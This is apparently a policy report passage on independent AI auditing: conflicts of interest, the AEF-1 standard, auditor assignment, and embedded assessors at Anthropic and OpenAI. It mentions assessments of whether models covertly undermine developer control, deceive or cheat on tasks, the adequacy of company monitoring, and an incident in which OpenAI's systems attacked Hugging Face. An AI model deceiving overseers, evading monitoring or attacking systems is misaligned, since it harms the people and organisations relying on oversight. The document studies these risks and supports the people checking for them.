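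*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and could try another agency if the first didn't give the top grade. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

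An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access and sometimes for free computing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access had partial independence at most. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The dependence is still a practical risk, because a developer that gives an evaluator free credits can also stop giving them.

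### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Most proposals for protecting AI auditors' independence borrow from financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. It is a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission and funded by compulsory fees from listed companies and securities brokers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

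The basic conflict of interest remains, because a listed company still chooses its auditor, through a committee of its directors, and still pays for the audit. The compulsory fees pay only for the oversight. The law reduces the danger in other ways. A listed company must be audited, and if it changes auditors, it must tell investors and disclose recent disagreements with the previous auditor.

Most AI companies can respond to a harsh audit by not commissioning another, at least until laws that require audits take effect. There are also very few AI companies to audit. A large accounting firm can afford to lose a client, but an evaluator with five equally paying clients would lose a fifth of its income. Accountants can use their profession's detailed standards to show that another accountant did the job badly, but AI auditors still lack such standards. Investors can also sue accountants over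 false accounts, whereas a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed AI verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

### The AEF-1 conditions

The best-known attempt to write rules for independent AI evaluation is AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist for evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

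Several of the conditions concern the work itself. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator needs:

- at least open-ended access to put questions to the model, and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results

The evaluator also has to be open about its methods. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. These disclosures cover equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator (2.4(3)), and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor (2.4(5)).

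AEF-1 also covers pay that depends on the findings, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Anyone who directly owns shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in the evaluation.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) says that evaluators who work inside an AI company should have no other significant commercial business with it, and should have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly rules out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. Anthropic is working with two nonprofits, METR and SecureBio, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Whether Accenture would satisfy the Forum's conditions depends on how much other business it does with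 Anthropic.

### Joe Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The most obvious is that the employment question covers only current employment. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "No".

METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR's checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR apparently disclosed the talks without a specific prompt. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention that past job.

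A cooling-off period would deal with some of these cases. The scientific journal *PNAS* has a disclosure rule that treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the previous 48 months. A ban of that length would be too strict, because in December 2026 it would exclude nearly everyone who had worked at a leading AI company since the release of ChatGPT. Accounting has a shorter period for moves from auditor to client. Under US law, a listed company that wants to hire a member of its audit team into a senior finance post generally has to wait a year or change auditors.

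Evaluators who are discussing a job with the company they are evaluating seem to need a stricter rule than those who used to work there, because they could gain personally from that particular report. A sensible policy would require evaluators to disclose recent jobs and consulting, and to leave the project if they begin such discussions.

Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 bars control by the developer but not by its competitors. OpenAI has appointed Goodfire as an assessor, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from serving as OpenAI's assessor. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of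 a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader objection about donors in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support many of the Forum's members. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the members. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had this relationship with the groups that inspected them. According to the second post, AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

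An invented case in the second post combines several of the gaps. A founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father may have an investment in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job. He also worries that the company won't invite him to evaluate it again if his report is critical. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

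Adan and colleagues take a more favourable view of charitable money. They count a grant as under the evaluator's control because the AI company cannot withdraw it during the funded period. That is an advantage over free credits, but it doesn't answer the objection about donors' interests. Bak-Coleman documents connections without showing that any of them changed a finding, and says the problem is the structure and whether the public can trust it. Some donors may even want harsher findings, because they fund this work out of fear of AI. Evaluators could address the issue at little cost by requiring large donors to declare their AI holdings and publishing the answers.

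Social ties are harder to regulate. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, which generally treat living with or dating the people being audited as a conflict. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test, but it would work better if someone outside METR applied it.

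The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second post within two days of its publication. People involved in the project had answered the first by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose potential conflicts is arguably broad enough to cover a job offer, but Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt would catch it. The Forum could address this by adding questions about the past four years, pending job offers and donors.

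Bak-Coleman's remaining criticism is that a company can use future access to influence a current evaluation. Extra questions would not help with this, because readers already know that the evaluator wants future access. The influence ends only if someone other than the company decides who gets that access.

### Consulting bans and standard contracts

An auditor who also advises a company may end up checking their own advice, and may earn more from the advice than from the audit. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as US law stops accountants from selling some services to companies they audit. The ban would need to cover related firms, or a consultancy could audit a company through one subsidiary and advise it through another. It would also affect the outside help that some AI developers now use to supplement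 their own safety testing. A small specialist firm might have to choose between helping a developer build a test and auditing the result.

Standard contracts would also help, because an evaluator who negotiates alone and insists on strong protections may lose the job to one who accepts weaker ones. If all companies and evaluators used the same contract, evaluators would have less reason to give up protections to win work.

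Such a contract could make the Forum's conditions enforceable, including limits on confidentiality agreements and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. It could also adopt Kalkar and colleagues' system of paying at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final report. The evaluator would get no bonus for a favourable result, and no extra pay for finding more failures, since that would create the opposite bias. But a contract for this year's audit cannot oblige the company to hire the same evaluator next year.

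### The clearinghouse and other ways to assign auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed letting a new federal body choose auditors. Congress would create the clearinghouse, which would oversee AI auditing firms under direct government supervision. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign an accredited auditor to each audit. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, including support for new auditing firms.

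Under this plan, an auditor who wanted more work would have to satisfy the clearinghouse instead of the company, so the plan is the most direct answer to the problem of future access. Its main weakness is that the fee is optional. A company that feared a strict auditor could stay out and hire its own auditor, unless customers, insurers or the law insisted on an audit through the clearinghouse. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight might also face political pressure, since the Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

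Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund for audits, on a sliding scale that reflects the complexity of the work. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or recognise to check AI systems, would carry out the audits. Qualified IVOs would bid for each audit by submitting a plan of the tests and the access they need.

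An independent committee would oversee the choice of auditor and compare prices only among bids that met the requirements for expertise and security. It could rotate the work among qualified bidders. The company could object to an auditor over a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick the auditor. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests and second opinions, which neither the company nor the first auditor could veto.

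This proposal is more complete than the optional fee, but it needs legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet. Some of its authors work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from guaranteed funding.

A voluntary pool would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an AI Assessment Fund, initially financed by the founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Pooling would weaken the link between a company's payment and its own audit. But the few contributors could still all prefer lenient auditors, and any of them could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which still relies on Meta for further money.

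Assigning auditors to companies also has drawbacks. A new auditor needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and each change of auditor exposes the company's secrets to more people. Appointing auditors for several years would reduce both problems, and the assigning body would still decide whether to renew the appointment.

### Accreditation and public registers

A body that assigns auditors first has to know who is qualified. The White House accord of 29 September commits AI companies to using outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in the November article *Schellman CEO*, criticises it for not defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, published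 methods and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring Schellman business and could keep out nonprofits and newcomers. Still, the gap in the accord is real, and Desai also asks for standards that smaller AI developers can afford to meet.

Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked an auditor's competence and impartiality. It already exists for some AI work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, but those firms' checks do not cover a chatbot's answers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, there are not yet any criteria or institutions for certifying the people who evaluate AI systems.

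Approval of auditors would start with qualifications that can be checked now, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the field where people use the system, and quality control. Approval would cover only particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to evaluate AI tutors in schools could not automatically assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The oversight body would later review some of each firm's audits, including a random selection and any that had drawn credible complaints. A firm with serious or repeated deficiencies would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its status.

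Few governments require outside evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering both. The most explicit system for third-party certification was in Dubai's international financial centre, where the data protection commissioner used existing powers to accredit certification bodies. Other governments could probably move faster by extending their existing powers.

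A public register would let customers look up an auditor before relying on a report. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A useful entry would list the kinds of work the auditor is approved for, its main funders and any sanctions. A bare list of names could mislead people into treating registration as proof of competence.

### The supply of qualified assessors

There seems to be no reliable count of qualified AI auditors, partly because there is no agreed qualification. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They share the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern about a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers know the same people and think alike about risk. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further in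 the short run, so there is good reason to fund training and new firms at the same time.

Auditing AI requires assurance skills as well as technical ones. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. A new service from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines an examination of an organisation's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

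An audit of a chatbot's safety for teenagers would also need a clinician who could recognise dangerous advice, a statistician, and people who know how teenagers write. Few firms employ all of them. Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists form a consortium or work as subcontractors, with one lead organisation accountable for the result. A small group with rare expertise could then take part without meeting every security and management requirement alone.

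For individuals, Kalkar and colleagues suggest a professional certificate that holders would renew periodically, as some privacy specialists do every two years. They also suggest practical tests like those that forensic laboratories use, some of them hidden among the evaluator's ordinary cases. An examiner could give AI auditors a model with a planted fault, as researchers do in auditing games, to test whether they can find a problem and not only describe the right method.

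To be independent, new evaluators need not only training but also computing power and access to models that others can't easily withdraw. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

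## Assessors inside AI companies, and what they may publish

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can see far more than a customer, but usually has to let the company check the report before anyone else reads it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The terms the two companies announced in October and November differ considerably.

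### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic has no veto. However, the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic describes this right as narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

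Anthropic wants some information kept confidential because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and then give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks, but readers can check those conclusions only against the evidence that remains after redaction.

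In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Other researchers can't repeat an analysis of data that only Anthropic and METR hold.

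### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own scope.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |
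| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from scores on its attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That seems right, since Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The other three arrangements are closer to an audit.

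Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing much more than the finished model that assessors usually test: selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged.

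Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read some of OpenAI's internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the assessment.

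If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get the unredacted findings. Transluce controls the wording of its public report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. This is reasonable while the company fixes a dangerous weakness, provided the delay has a firm limit.

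A stricter term stops Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users but the released ones did not, it could tell the committee but not the public. Yet the risk from models that a company uses before release is one of the main reasons for putting assessors inside the company. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it intends to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

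NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx says the scopes are very narrow, only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

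Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor with complete records of one training run may be able to judge that run well, but would not find a problem in another run or overhear staff discussing it. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September pledge, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

### Talking to employees

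Employees can tell an assessor which tests the company abandoned, which warnings it ignored and where to look next. Apollo has a list of OpenAI staff it may talk to. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings. But an employee who wants to report a problem that management denies needs to be able to do so without management knowing. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential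 part of the agreement.

Employees also have to believe that talking to an assessor is safe. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

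It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. Either way, an employee who has read about the case may wonder which conversations with an assessor are allowed. Written rules that define what staff can discuss and protect them when they do would help both sides. Without such rules, an assessor who hears no complaints can't tell whether staff have none or are afraid to make them.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

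METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the evidence for them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

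In October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It found the report's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment, and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The conclusion that the risk is low may therefore not hold for Anthropic's next, more capable model.

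METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

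This work began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic uses its redaction rights than of what the six evaluators will be able to find.

A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private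 version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. An outside tester could not have found this discrepancy, but METR had the private figures. It calculated from them that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### What a reader can conclude from a redacted report

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in November but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

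Readers can still check part of the argument. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines test scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. From this evidence alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had accelerated, but should be much less sure that it had doubled.

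METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on this conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

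Redactions can also distort the balance of the evidence without any intent to mislead. If an assessor makes six worrying findings and four reassuring ones, and the company removes five of the worrying ones because they reveal how it trains its models, the public sees four reassuring findings and one worrying one. Similarly, in the October review, examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers knew this only because METR told them how the missing examples had affected its view.

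Heavy redaction doesn't show that a company is hiding bad news, however. In November the headline finding was alarming, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it. Some redactions are also unimportant. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers who trust METR can treat that report almost as if it were complete.

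One remedy is to let a second body read the full text. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules could also check METR's reasoning, with less risk to Anthropic's secrets. Transluce's arrangement already includes a second reader, but that reader is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

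Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can make the difficult scientific judgements themselves and have to trust only that the evaluators are not lying. Publication also helps outsiders recognise weak or overly friendly evaluators, and lets companies learn from each other's safety methods. This last benefit conflicts with Anthropic's wish not to help competitors. A company could often publish how it monitors its models without revealing how it makes them more capable, but a study of research speed is mostly about the latter.

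### What a useful report contains

An assessor's report should start with its scope, including the questions the assessor could not answer. Apollo has promised to list these. The report should then describe the access the assessor received and anything the company refused. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material METR saw, including five passages missing from the public risk report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark where this material had influenced its conclusions.

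Readers need enough detail about the methods to judge the work. After investigating an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its code or the prompts it used. The assessors' report should also state how uncertain the conclusions are and whether the assessors disagreed. Brinsa attributes the estimate of doubled progress to "most" of the METR staff who worked on it. It would help to know what the others thought and why.

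The assessor should mark each important redaction where it occurs, describe the kind of evidence removed, and say whether that evidence strengthened or weakened the conclusion. Readers can't work out which findings to doubt from a general note that the company removed confidential material. If even a description would reveal the secret, the assessor can at least say that the finding relies on evidence nobody else can check.

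The report should also include the company's response alongside the findings. The company should say which findings it accepts, what it will change and by when, and who is responsible. In May METR recommended a larger survey sample, more detailed answer options and other sources of evidence. It then reviewed the changes Anthropic was expected to make and published both versions of its review, so readers could see what it had thought before the corrections. If a chatbot had given teenagers self-harm instructions, the assessor should also repeat the failed tests with new wording after the company says it has fixed the problem.

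## What respondents said about requiring audits

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. In a 2023 public consultation, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked whether outside checks should depend on such invitations. It received more than 1,400 replies, which contain most of the arguments people still use for and against compulsory audits.

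### What NTIA asked and who replied

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* came out on 13 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT, and comments were due by 12 June. NTIA asked 34 questions about how to give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective and safe. It wanted to know what audits are for, who should pay for them, and whether they can have any effect without legal standards behind them. One question, on generative AI, was how audits could inform people about a language model that other firms build into their products. NTIA also asked whether trade secrets, cost and the shortage of measurable standards were obstacles.

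NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing on an organisation's behalf. Companies and trade associations made up approximately 48% of this second group (about 84 comments), advocacy nonprofits 37% (about 65), and academic and other research bodies 15% (about 26).

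An NTIA employee read every comment, and the agency organised them by theme, citing individual comments in footnotes. It was much less precise about how many respondents held each view. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) describes the main points of agreement as "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments". NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports, without giving numbers, that "many" respondents wanted compulsory measures, "others" thought voluntary commitments were enough, and "plenty" were in between.

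There was fairly broad support for stricter scrutiny of riskier systems, checks throughout a system's life, more standardised tests and disclosures, and a larger federal role. But a company could accept all of this and still want to check its own systems, and respondents disagreed mainly about whether the law should require someone outside the company to do it.

### The case for compulsory checks

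The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, called for mandatory audits and told NTIA that voluntary evaluations were not enough. Other respondents gave commercial reasons for requiring audits. One argued that companies have little incentive to commission outside audits unless the law or a customer demands them. Another thought that market pressure, if it had any effect, would favour lax audits. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wanted mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications. It added in its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) that these would have no meaningful effect without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

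Schwartz and Brookman (2023), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, made a similar argument in more detail. They wanted independent testing of high-risk AI for accuracy, fairness, privacy and other properties, with public results and a regulator able to act on them. As part of their case against relying on voluntary testing, they noted that Amazon and Clearview AI had for years declined to submit their facial recognition algorithms to a NIST test of accuracy and bias, although Clearview eventually agreed.

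They also warned that a company can learn that its product is harmful and keep selling it, especially if the harm is closely tied to its revenue. An audit requirement therefore needs a regulator with enough staff to read and follow up on the reports. Schwartz and Brookman pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of US consumer law, had fewer employees than in 1979.

Respondents were less sure that anyone could audit ChatGPT, because it often gives different answers to the same prompt and because "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a creative request. The variation in answers no longer seems a serious problem, since auditors can repeat their prompts. Accuracy is still hard to define for creative requests, and an auditor can deal with that only by choosing a narrower criterion.

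OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should be enough on matters such as testing before release. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) instead proposed making external red teaming a condition of releasing advanced AI systems, either through a central body such as NIST or by giving researchers API access. This would require less than an audit, because a red team does not have to reach an overall conclusion.

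One of Anthropic's conditions was that good external red-teaming services exist before the rule took effect, because nearly all the people with the right skills worked at private AI labs. It also wanted assessments to be "robust but lightweight", with auditors collecting only the information they needed. In the longer term, it proposed that regulators set a risk threshold. A company whose model exceeded the threshold without adequate safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify the regulators. Researchers had not yet worked out where that threshold should be.

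A rule like this would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that did no such testing, so the proposal was partly in Anthropic's own interest. Even so, Anthropic conceded the main point that opponents were contesting. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was calling for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal. By then, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for voluntary government access to models before release.

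PwC, the accounting firm, suggested a compromise in which companies would have to disclose any third-party assurance they had obtained, or state that they had obtained none. This would be cheap and could begin before standards were settled, but a company could satisfy it with a very weak audit. PwC sells assurance, as do the accounting firms represented by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ). CAQ's *Comment Letter* (2023) supported AI safety standards and monitoring of compliance.

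Some critics of the industry distrusted audits too. Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the privacy group EPIC argued in a joint paper, quoted by NTIA, that rules relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They were particularly worried about audits by the company itself or its contractors. New York City's law on hiring tools supports this objection, because the audit it requires is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The best answer is probably Schwartz and Brookman's, which is to tie the audit to a legal standard that the product itself has to meet.

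### The case against, and how it has aged

NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises the opposition. TechNet, which represents technology companies, called mandatory independent audits premature. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the government to let companies assess themselves rather than impose uniform requirements for third-party assessment. The HR Policy Association, whose members run personnel departments at large employers, opposed any such requirement for employment "at this time". The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, called third-party audits an immature way to detect or reduce bias.

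#### Missing standards

The strongest objection was that auditors had no agreed standards to apply. The HR Policy Association said there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias and fairness in AI. Supporters of audits largely agreed that standards were lacking. Anthropic called existing evaluations "an incomplete patchwork" and said they were slow to build. Its example was a benchmark for social bias in question answering, which took seven doctoral students and a professor six months, or about two and a half person-years of work.

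This objection is weaker than it was in 2023. An auditor can now use ISO/IEC 42001 to judge how a company manages risk, and AEF-1 and NIST's draft guidance to judge how well someone ran a test. But none of these sets a limit on harmful answers, so the objection still applies to outcomes almost as strongly as it did then.

Later research has made the claim about bias partly out of date. A study of hiring algorithms by Bommasani and colleagues showed that outsiders can detect bias on a large scale if they have the records. But the result depended on examining each position separately. Two competent auditors who grouped the same data differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions, which supports the HR Policy Association's underlying concern.

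The association also thought that audits might deepen mistrust of AI systems. This could well happen if audits contradict each other and follow no common standard. But people should trust a product less if it is unsafe.

#### Cost

The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Brundage and colleagues' 2026 figure for an AAL-1 audit is in the same range. In its letter, *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), the Chamber favoured filling gaps in existing law according to risk.

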